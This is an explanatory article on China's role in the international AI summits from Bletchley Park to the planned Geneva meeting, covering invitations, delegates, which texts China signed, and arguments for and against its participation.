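# China and the AI safety summits: disputes over its participation and the alternatives it has built

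## The AI summits since 2023 and the Chinese bodies involved

The AI summits are international meetings on artificial intelligence, each hosted by a different government. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India followed, and Switzerland will hold the fifth in June 2027. China is the second-largest AI power after the United States, so every host has to decide whether Chinese officials can attend, and which sessions. China has also been building alternatives to the summits. It sponsors resolutions at the United Nations and gathers governments and companies each year at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai.

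### The summits in order

| Host | Date | Name | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Safety of the most advanced models |
| South Korea (Seoul), with the United Kingdom | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| France (Paris) | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
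| India (New Delhi) | February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Development and wider access to AI |
| Switzerland (Geneva) | 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |
| United Arab Emirates | 2028 | – | – |

Britain called the first meeting for the narrow purpose of identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the participants worried most that people might misuse such models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, or that the models might slip out of human control. They wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Most Western participants use "AI safety" to mean preventing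 harm of this kind, while Chinese officials use the term more broadly, to cover content and political security as well.

At the Seoul summit six months later, leaders put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) calls the three "inter-related goals". Most of the practical work was still about safety. Governments supported the creation of AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, large developers promised to write safety frameworks for their own frontier systems. The first draft of an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was also released for the summit.

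France widened the agenda much further. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics for Paris, of which "trust in AI" is the closest to safety. The signatories of the final statement, which Digital Watch reproduces in *AI Action Summit* (2025), gave safety one short paragraph commending the work done at Bletchley and Seoul. They gave more space to energy use, the labour market and AI in the public interest. They also confined the statement to civil uses of AI and noted that earlier summits had done the same. Military AI has a separate series of meetings.

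The New Delhi summit's declaration barely addressed safety, the original subject of the summits. India organised the event around seven pillars, or "chakras", including skills, science, energy efficiency and the spread of AI resources. The full declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "safety" or "frontier". It does have a section on "secure and trusted AI", in which the endorsers recognised industry-led voluntary measures and a shared library of tools and benchmarks. The declaration focuses on capacity-building, meaning help with computing power, skills, data and infrastructure so that poorer countries can develop and use AI.

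The names of the meetings show the same shift, from safety to action to impact. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* describes a sharper one, from existential risk at Bletchley to development and inclusion in New Delhi. This slightly overstates Bletchley's focus, since the Bletchley Declaration does not use the word "existential" and its signatories already welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. Later summits changed how much attention each subject received.

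The Swiss have put safety back into the plan for the 2027 summit in Geneva, as part of one of their two priorities. One priority is AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the other is its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will coordinate the preparations. The summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual event of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. NDTV (2026) reported that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti wants the summit to produce "stable and effective processes for international dialogue". The government expects the main event to cost about six million Swiss francs, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

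Hosting has spread beyond Western states, though not steadily. South Korea, the second host, organised its summit jointly with Britain. India was the first host from the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Switzerland will host next, followed by the United Arab Emirates. *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (Swissinfo, 2026) reports that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the Geneva meeting while in New Delhi and said his country would work with the Emirates on the summit after it.

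*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a policy memo on how the meetings work, finds that each summit's main focus has mostly followed the host country's national priorities. The choice of host therefore largely settles the agenda. A government concerned about catastrophic risk would plan a different summit from one that wants cheap computing power for its universities.

### What a signature means and who draws up the guest list

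A summit declaration is a political statement that creates no legal duty. None of the four texts so far sets a deadline or provides for inspections or penalties.

The European Union's handling of the Paris statement shows that governments take the wording of such texts seriously, even though nobody can enforce them. In November 2024 the European Commission told the member states that it meant to endorse the summit's statements, which would take the form of a "non-binding instrument". On 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. National delegations went through drafts at three working-party meetings in January 2025, and the Commission submitted a revised final version on 4 February, six days before the summit opened. Officials evidently took this care because they expect others to quote the wording back at them.

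Neither the New Delhi declaration nor the Bletchley declaration requires the states that sign it to change their laws. The New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages, and its endorsers only "take note" of most of the initiatives it covers. The Bletchley text is less explicit. In it, governments recognised that their approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

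Signing requires so little of governments that they can also do it late. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the meeting. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsing countries and organisations when the text came out. The Indian ministry's list has since reached 92: 90 countries, including China and the United States, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence of agreement on anything demanding, and it may instead suggest that the text was mild enough for everyone to sign.

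The host of each summit "has typically held the prerogative to determine participation", according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. The series has no charter or membership, so no state has a right to a seat, and an uninvited state has no body to appeal to. A follow-up from the Oxford Martin School, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*, still finds informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. The first memo considers one alternative, a "troika" in which the current, previous and next hosts would decide the guest list together.

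A government can also be invited to a summit but not to all of its meetings. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union joined in the declaration, but Britain invited only some of them to a leaders' session on the second day, where that smaller group agreed on an additional statement. Seoul followed the same format. Its best-known document, the Seoul Declaration, came from the leaders' session and carries the names of ten countries and the European Union, far fewer than took part in the full summit.

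The 2027 Geneva summit may not have a separate leaders' session with a shorter guest list. To limit costs, the Swiss plan to hold no meeting of heads of state and government, according to Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027*.

### Who acts for China

"Chinese participation" can mean that diplomats, regulators, academics or a company took part, so accounts that China did and did not sign up in Seoul could both be accurate. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, records that the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. However, China's government is not on the list of leaders who adopted the Seoul Declaration.

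Several government agencies share responsibility for AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which analyzes the American and Chinese bureaucracies ahead of new talks between the two countries, describes a split between the people who negotiate abroad and those who hold power over AI at home.

China's foreign ministry represents the country in international talks on AI and sets out broad principles on safety and sovereignty, but it does not regulate AI companies. Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that do. The ministry relies on outside experts, notably those at an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The institute's founding dean, Xue Lan, also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, so a Chinese professor at a conference may have close ties to the state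 but no authority to make commitments on its behalf.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator. The CAC requires security assessments from developers of large language models, and its filing and registration system is the main approval step for generative AI services. It also oversees online information, public opinion, recommendation algorithms and data. Zhuang Rongwen, its head since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. The same agency approves models and polices online content, which partly explains why "AI safety" in official Chinese usage extends to political content.

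Three other bodies have large domestic roles and less to do with controlling what a model may do:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards. Asia Society also connects it with computing infrastructure and with procurement rules that affect foreign AI chips in state systems.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, coordinates investment and data-centre building. It has gained influence over AI policy, but Asia Society sees its interest as infrastructure and industrial growth, with little attention to the safety of frontier models.
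- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and shapes innovation strategy. It also has a diplomatic role, since one of its vice ministers has from time to time represented China at international AI safety meetings, including Paris in 2025.

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, is less well known abroad but probably a more useful guide to what Chinese officials regard as an AI risk. Under the CAC's guidance, it and the national computer emergency centre issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The second version covers loss of control and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and adds a system for grading risks. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official classification of frontier risks. TC260 drafts documents, but the CAC has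 the power to clear a service for release.

Other agencies play smaller roles. The Ministry of Public Security enforces network security, the commerce ministry controls exports and can join talks, and the armed forces follow AI through their own channels. Asia Society suspects that some of the most influential actors, including parts of the security apparatus, rarely meet foreigners. Outside analysis of this system is limited, but it seems that a principle accepted by a foreign ministry delegate at a summit will affect Chinese AI companies only once the CAC or another domestic agency turns it into a requirement.

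The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of existing research institutions and has no regulatory power.

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. It was a Track 1 dialogue, the diplomatic term for talks between officials. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and the White House and the State Department led the American side.

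Track 1.5 meetings bring officials and outside experts together. The Paris summit's discussion of AI and energy fit that description because governments, companies and researchers took part, but diplomats more often use the term for closed meetings where officials speak unofficially.

In Track 2 talks, nobody takes part in an official capacity. Scientists from China and the West have met since 2023 in one such series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and issued joint statements on lines that AI development should not cross. Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua. Both have influence with the Chinese government but no formal authority to negotiate for it.

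## How summit hosts decide whether to seat China

A summit host makes five decisions about China, and each can go a different way:

- whether to invite China at all
- whom to accept as its delegate
- which sessions to open to that delegate
- whether to seek China's signature, and on which texts
- whether to give Chinese officials or experts a part in the work before and after the meeting

The 2023 dispute in Britain was almost entirely about whether to invite China. The other decisions drew less attention but did more to determine what the Chinese delegation could do at the summit.

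### The invitation to Bletchley Park

Britain's first statements about the summit seemed to leave China out. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the meeting on 7 June 2023. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised to bring together "key countries" and stressed the role of "likeminded allies and companies". It did not say whether China was a key country, although it ranked China ahead of Britain in AI. Downing Street also called the summit an opportunity for "like-minded countries", a phrase diplomats normally use for states with similar political values. When reporters asked whether this meant an alliance against China and Russia, Sunak's spokesman said no and described a global effort to understand the technology and its risks, according to City AM's *Sunak in DC*.

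By August British officials wanted China to come, but Japan reportedly did not. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported this, citing government sources in both countries, and Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, relayed its account. Japan had told Britain that it would not support an invitation. It thought it was too early to bring China into top-level talks when the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, had not yet reached its own consensus. The G7 had started work on generative AI only that May, at a summit Japan hosted in Hiroshima. Nikkei also mentioned proposals for separate meetings, including one for G7 leaders alone. Cui Hongjian of the China Institute of International Studies gave Global Times a different explanation, that Japan wanted to be the only Asian country in the discussion.

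There is less evidence about other allies. Air Street Press, the publication of a venture capital firm, argued against inviting China and repeated a press report that China would probably attend "in some capacity" over the objections of the European Union, the United States and Japan. Asia Business Daily's *Will the AI Summit in the UK this Fall Take Place?* predicted that Britain's allies would oppose sharing AI-related information with China. Of these governments, only Japan's reasons for objecting have been reported. The American vice president and the president of the European Commission both attended the Bletchley summit, whatever the United States and the European Union had said in private.

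James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed China's invitation on 19 September, three weeks after becoming the first holder of his office to visit the country in five years. The timing was awkward because the public had just learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. The researcher said he was innocent. LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) reports that Sunak's spokesman did not answer directly when reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded. He called China "an authoritarian country" and "a significant challenge", and said Britain would engage with it only where this served the British public.

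The government had in effect decided that a country no longer had to share Britain's values to be invited, if its presence served Britain's interests. An MP asked the science department what assessment it had made of the invitation's effect on national security. The written answer, *China* (UK Parliament, 2023), explained the policy but described no assessment. The department said that frontier AI could help people mount biological or cyber attacks, and that because such risks are international, Britain could not protect its public while excluding one of the leading AI nations.

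A week before the summit, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation to China and asked him to withdraw it, according to City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reported that critics likened the policy to "appeasement". Sunak answered in a speech on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

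Even after China accepted the invitation, Britain did not know whether it would attend. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* reported that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the BBC that China had accepted but that ministers would "wait and see". LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* reported that Sunak would not promise Chinese attendance with "100% certainty" either. Sunak had by then accepted the political damage of inviting China without any guarantee that it would come.

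Inviting China seems to have done Rishi Sunak little harm. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, thought the prime minister had ridden out the controversy. Gill also noted in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that Elon Musk, one of the guests, had called China's involvement "essential".

### The delegate and the second day

Downing Street let Beijing choose its delegate. It would not say whether Britain had invited President Xi Jinping, and Sunak's spokesman said each country would decide on "the appropriate representative". China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. A host has little influence over whom a country sends, but the choice matters because Wu's ministry does not decide which AI services may operate in China.

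Wu spoke at the opening plenary on the first day, sharing a stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. The Chinese delegation asked for cooperation on safety and more representation of developing countries in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. For *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) asked Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to interpret the speech. Drexel heard two disagreements with the West. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which some in the West had begun to doubt because anyone can misuse a model that is free to download. He also said that all nations had a right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to American limits on chip exports. The United States had tightened those limits on 17 October,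 two weeks before the summit. Despite these disagreements, both China and the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day.

Wu was not seen in public on the second day and was missing from the handshakes and the group photograph. Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called "a small group of like-minded senior representatives", and the British list of participants did not include China. When a journalist asked Sunak at his closing news conference why he had excluded China from the final day, he did not answer directly. The next day the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended the meeting. Reuters first reported this in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), and The Japan Times (2023) also carried the story.

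Reuters gave several possible reasons for Britain's silence. Dowden had told Bloomberg TV on the first day that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join". Britain may also have wanted to present a united front, since China did not back the agreement on testing AI models that the second-day meeting produced. Protocol may have been another reason, because Wu was junior to the other participants. The Chinese ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British and declined to say why it had not supported the testing agreement.

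It seems safe to say that Wu attended a closed session on the second day, but it is less clear whether Sunak chaired it. Wu's ministry called it a ministerial meeting, while Reuters treated it as the one Sunak chaired. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an academic commentary, places him at "closed-door government leaders' meetings". *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a different impression. It reports that Britain and South Korea used the same invitation list for Seoul as for Bletchley and invited China "to only the ministerial meeting". *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, names China among 27 visiting governments but does not list them by session.

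The ambiguity was probably useful to both governments. Britain could show its allies a like-minded group with no Chinese delegate in the picture, and China could say that nobody had shut it out. Beijing had warned against a partial role beforehand. Two days before Cleverly confirmed the invitation, the state newspaper China Daily had published an editorial whose headline accused Sunak's government of politicising AI if it held the summit "without Beijing's full participation". (China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) appeared on 17 September.)

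The Seoul summit separated its sessions much more clearly. Leaders met by video on 21 May 2024 without China, and ministers met in person the next day with China present. Because the leaders met first, the hosts also avoided the awkwardness of asking a delegate to leave halfway through. If Switzerland keeps to its plan to hold no leaders' session in Geneva in 2027, it will not have to decide whether to include China in one.

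### What China has signed

China has signed the main declaration at three of the four summits. It did not sign the one at Seoul, which came from a leaders' session that China was not invited to.

| Summit | Chinese delegate | Sessions attended | Signed | Not signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, vice minister of science and technology | Opening plenary and first day; a closed session on the second day, according to his ministry | Bletchley Declaration | Second-day agreement on model testing |
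| Seoul, 2024 | Government officials | Ministers' session | – | Seoul Declaration (leaders only); Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| Paris, 2025 | Zhang Guoqing, vice premier | Main summit | Final statement | – |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Chen Jiachang, vice minister of science and technology | Plenary; Chinese expert in a preparatory working group | New Delhi declaration | – |

The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the most informative case because this time Chinese officials were openly present and still did not sign. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on thresholds for "severe risk", the point at which an AI system becomes too dangerous without further safeguards. The thresholds would cover, among other things, systems that evade human oversight and, according to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, systems that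 help build biological and chemical weapons. The press release adds that the countries would also cooperate on guidelines for safety testing. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent both report that China was at the ministerial meetings but was not part of the agreement.

China was not speaking for the developing world when it refused to join the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which lists India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines. Brazil and Ireland, which had both gone to Bletchley, are also missing from the list, though their absence drew little comment.

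China did not sign two texts after meetings it attended, or says it attended, and both deal with testing models. It has signed broad declarations about risks and benefits. Beijing has not explained the difference. One plausible reason is that the states best placed to do the testing were Britain and the United States, which had both announced AI safety institutes at Bletchley. A government that regards advanced AI as a strategic asset would be slow to endorse a system in which foreign state bodies examine its companies' models. Zhipu AI was less cautious than its government and was one of 16 firms that made voluntary commitments in Seoul, according to China Daily (2024).

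The positions reversed in Paris, where China signed the final statement and the United States and Britain refused. Britain said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. China also sent a much higher-ranking delegate than the vice minister who had gone to Bletchley. Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier, came as Xi's special representative. A year later, all three countries accepted the New Delhi declaration and are named on the list published with it (AI Impact Summit, 2026).

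The delegates named in the table came from the science ministry or from the top of the government. *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026), by Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, mentions officials from the foreign ministry, the science ministry and the Chinese embassy accompanying Chen in New Delhi, but nobody from the CAC. A host that wants to discuss how China approves its models would need someone from the CAC to attend, or at least someone who could speak for it.

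### India's invitation and the work around a summit

India's decision to invite China had as much to do with relations between the two countries as with AI. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the Indian technology ministry, confirmed a formal invitation in late December 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* called it a sign that ties were gradually easing. When Beijing accepted, the Indian consul general in Shanghai spoke of "growing positive momentum", NDTV reported, and linked the decision to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's trip to China in August 2025 for a regional summit. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *India invites China to AI summit, eyes balance between global tech powers* (2025) saw the invitation as an effort to engage a major player in AI. Britain's invitation in 2023 similarly came just after Cleverly tried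 to repair relations with Beijing. The disagreement before Bletchley is the best documented of those over inviting China.

India gave a Chinese vice minister a plenary speaking slot, but on the sidelines of the summit it also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for semiconductor supply chains that Fortune describes as an effort to counter China in AI. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel were already members. This suggests that hosts can give China a seat without aligning with it.

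Chen used his speech to present Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for how countries should manage AI. He promised support for AI development in the Global South. Few Chinese people seem to have attended beyond the official delegation. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an industry newsletter item, notes that the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year and quotes one participant who called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". A host can therefore unintentionally reduce Chinese attendance through its choice of dates.

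India also let a Chinese expert into the preparatory work. Liang Zheng, vice dean of the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan founded, sat on a working group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency". According to the institute, he took part in several rounds of consultations and made detailed recommendations on the group's output and the summit's final documents. That is more influence than most signatories get, since the text is usually finished before delegates arrive for the plenary. But the subject was not sensitive for national security. The corresponding passage in the New Delhi declaration covers energy-efficient AI and resilient infrastructure.

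The follow-up to Bletchley built on the second-day session, which produced the outcomes on safety testing. Leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) acknowledged those outcomes at the start of their Statement of Intent, and governments then formed a network of AI safety institutes, which China has not joined. At each stage, the states that continued the work came from the narrower second-day group. China's exclusion from the follow-up therefore needed no separate announcement, because it resulted from the decision about which sessions to open.

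### The case against a seat

Truss wrote that Beijing has "a fundamentally different attitude to the West" about AI, treating it as a means of state control and a tool of national security. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* quotes her reminding Sunak that Dowden himself, as digital secretary in 2020, had ordered Huawei's equipment out of Britain's 5G phone networks, and saying that the same thinking should have guided the guest list. Suspected espionage added to the concern. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had warned that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people, according to the South China Morning Post.

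The comparison with Huawei is weak in one respect. Equipment in a phone network carries other people's communications for years, while a delegate at a plenary hears speeches and helps settle a text that the host is about to publish. The danger of leaks is much greater in closed discussions of how to test models or where their safeguards fail, but hosts can limit those to a smaller group, as Britain did. The security argument is therefore a good reason to restrict sessions and follow-up work, but not to deny China an invitation.

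A related concern is that people talk less freely when Chinese delegates are present. Before the Bletchley summit, *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, set out the views of a group of experts, who did not all agree that Britain should invite China. They thought an invitation might make other governments less keen to come, produce more disagreement, or prevent discussion of some important topics. They expected side meetings among smaller groups to reduce these problems without removing them, and suggested asking the other likely participants for their views.

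The first of these fears did not come true. Even Japan, whose government had reportedly opposed the invitation, sent a parliamentary vice-minister. It is harder to judge from outside how much frankness was lost. Hosts did find a way to discuss testing among themselves, in the second-day session at Bletchley and the leaders' session in Seoul, but this gave Beijing a grievance about its lesser status.

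Another objection rests on China's past conduct, and excluding China from some sessions would not answer it. Air Street Press saw little benefit for democracies in admitting a hostile state that, in its view, had a habit of "subverting international institutions", especially while the democracies still disagreed among themselves. Drexel told Henshall that American diplomats try to keep shared problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks separate from the wider rivalry, but find that China keeps using those problems as leverage. Drexel also suspected that taking part in safety talks might give Beijing more time to develop its own AI.

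Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave Henshall the standard reply, that the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies in 1968 but still agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted nuclear weapons to spread. The example shows that bitter rivals can cooperate on a narrow interest, but it is little evidence of what a summit can do, because the treaty is binding and comes with international inspections, and the AI summits have neither feature. Their informality also limits the harm a badly behaved guest could do, since there is little for anyone to take control of. The objection would be stronger if governments proposed to give China a role in a permanent body with real powers.

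Events since 2023 offer a better test of the fear that a Chinese seat would dilute the texts. If China's presence were the main cause of weak language, the texts it signed ought to be uniformly vaguer than those it did not. The record is mixed:

- At Bletchley, China signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm from frontier models. Its presence did not keep the strongest language about danger out of the text.
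- The agreements on testing and on severe-risk thresholds went ahead without Chinese signatures. China's refusal did not give it a veto.
- In Paris the United States and Britain were the ones who refused to sign.
- In New Delhi the declaration contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted. Here all the major powers signed.

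The New Delhi declaration fits the critics' prediction best, but its mildness is hard to blame on a Chinese vice minister. India had built the meeting around development from the start, the United States had already refused to sign the Paris text, and both had their own reasons for wanting a mild declaration. The critics are right that China did not sign the most specific texts in the series. Hosts have so far secured either China's agreement or detailed work on testing, but not both in the same document.

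A seat also confers some status. Just before the Bletchley summit, commentators in Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance* (2023) took the invitation as proof of China's importance to global cooperation on AI. That status is valuable to a government that wants recognition as a rule-maker, and Britain granted it before knowing whether Beijing would sign anything. The concession was probably small, because other governments could already see how much AI research China was doing.

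### The case for a seat

Supporters of inviting China argue that a safety rule does little good if a leading developer ignores it. Matt Schiavenza, an analyst quoted by Asia Business Daily, said nobody can solve the core problem of AI safety globally without China. Jonathan Berry, Britain's AI minister, also wanted China there, according to City AM's *UK minister: Include China in AI summit for 'safety of species'*. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who studies China's technological capabilities, told Henshall that the invitation mattered because China and the United States were the two major developers of frontier models.

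This premise was weaker in 2023 than it sounded. Ding himself pointed out that Baidu's Ernie, then China's best-known chatbot, was behind ChatGPT and sometimes performed worse even in Chinese. He expected heavy investment to change that, so the case for giving China a seat rested partly on a forecast, and on the view that rules are easier to agree on before a country catches up.

Another argument is that the two sides share some interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank making the case for British cooperation with China, observed that no government wants a powerful AI system that lies to its own developers, least of all inside a weapon or a power grid. Leading thinkers and policymakers in both countries were warning of such risks. If the interest is shared, China can act on it without trusting Britain or liking the United States. Cui gave a more practical reason to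 Global Times in August 2023, saying that a Chinese delegation would let Britain and others learn about China's progress and how it makes its rules.

Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) took a middle position, describing the summit as a chance for Britain to assert itself in AI governance but one that required "a delicate approach to China". Britain took roughly this approach, welcoming China on the first day and restricting its participation on the second.

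Sceptics reply that attending a summit is not the same as making a commitment. Drexel warned against concluding that the two powers were "coming together on AI" because they had signed the same declaration. He said Washington had declared "something close to economic war" on China by restricting exports of advanced chips and then tightening the restrictions just before the summit. The Bletchley Declaration did not address those controls, and Chinese officials at the summit spoke about them only indirectly. Trager, who was more hopeful, thought that many in the American government expected export controls to serve as a form of governance and that there were "real reasons to question" this. Drexel could imagine the controls having an unintended effect. If Chinese leaders came to believe they could not keep up, they might push for stricter international rules to slow the Americans down.

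Supporters of China's participation argue that a safety agreement would achieve little unless every leading developer took part. The four summits have not properly tested this claim because no host has tried to write a binding rule, and the three texts China signed require nothing of Chinese companies. By the same reasoning, an agreement without the United States would be at least as weak, and in Paris the Americans refused to sign even a voluntary text. Hosts who include China for this reason therefore also need to keep the United States involved, and the two aims can conflict.

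There is better evidence that inviting China brings more modest benefits. At Bletchley, China signed a declaration naming loss of control and misuse as serious dangers. After the summit, Sunak reminded reporters that some people had told him not to invite China and others had told him he would never get an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said. He was right about the declaration, which came on the first day, but he had no agreement with China on model testing, the subject of his own meeting the next day.

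## Why Beijing sees the summits as serving Western powers

China has not explained why it signed the broad summit declarations but stayed out of the agreements on model testing and risk thresholds. Chinese officials and scholars do say more generally what they dislike about the way other countries govern AI. Their complaints amount to three charges:

- A few rich states write rules that are meant for everyone.
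- Worry about frontier models crowds out development and access, which matter more to poorer countries.
- Foreign governments and companies use safety as a reason to hold China back.

Chinese criticism of American policy is not always criticism of the summits. In April 2026 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, urged the United States to stop "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), but he was answering an American accusation about the intellectual property of AI laboratories. The China Daily editorial published before Bletchley did criticise a summit, objecting that China might not be allowed to participate fully. Its call for a bigger Chinese part suggests that the state newspaper saw some value in the meeting.

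The United States has not hosted any of the summits, and it refused to sign the final statement in Paris. American chip policy is therefore poor evidence of the summits' purpose, unless something connects that policy to the summits.

### A few states writing rules for everyone

Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 5 June 2026 that "AI should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, *AI should not be owned by major countries*, 2026). She was responding to Western reporting on AI rivalry between China and the United States. China is itself a major country with a great deal of AI, so her remark makes more sense as a claim about who should make decisions about AI than about who should have it.

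The ministry made that claim more directly in September. It said that a few countries or companies acting alone could hardly find an effective solution, and that a global framework needed all countries to take part, as reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*. It called this approach "true multilateralism". The ministry was again responding to an American proposal, not a summit.

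The charge fits some parts of the summit series much better than others. Small groups of states produced the Seoul Declaration and the Bletchley agreement on testing, but several developing countries joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement, one of the most specific texts in the series. The New Delhi declaration was endorsed by 90 countries, the most for any summit text, though roughly a hundred of the United Nations' 193 members did not endorse it.

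Defenders of the summits can also point out that Britain invited China despite some political criticism, and that China signed three of the four main declarations. India then hosted the fourth summit and focused it on development, which makes that meeting hard to describe as Western-controlled.

These replies answer the claim that the summits shut China out, but not the complaint about who runs them. The host decides what role each invited country gets, and China has never hosted. But the summits have produced very little that could count as a rule, and even the governments that attended the Seoul summit have no duty to apply its risk thresholds. The charge that the summits serve Western powers is most persuasive as a warning about the future. If the states that now test models together later make their methods a requirement for trade or market access, other countries will have to meet standards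 they had no part in writing.

### Danger before development

In the same June remarks, Mao said China wanted an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment for AI development". Her description of that goal did not mention dangerous models, though she did not say that safety work crowds out development.

In September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit, China had also chosen capacity-building as the topic of a meeting it held with Zambia at the UN headquarters in New York, where it announced a plan "for Good and for All", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *【双语】外交部例行记者会* (2024).

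Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes the complaint more carefully. He told Lianhe Zaobao that the two countries agree that safety is needed but disagree about how it relates to development and who gets to define the safety rules.

The criticism that the agenda gave development too little attention is mostly fair for Bletchley, where the declaration treated the subject as secondary. It became less accurate with each summit as the hosts gave more room to other subjects. China signed the Paris and New Delhi texts, as one would expect if the agenda had been the problem. But it had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which contained more about catastrophic harm than any later declaration.

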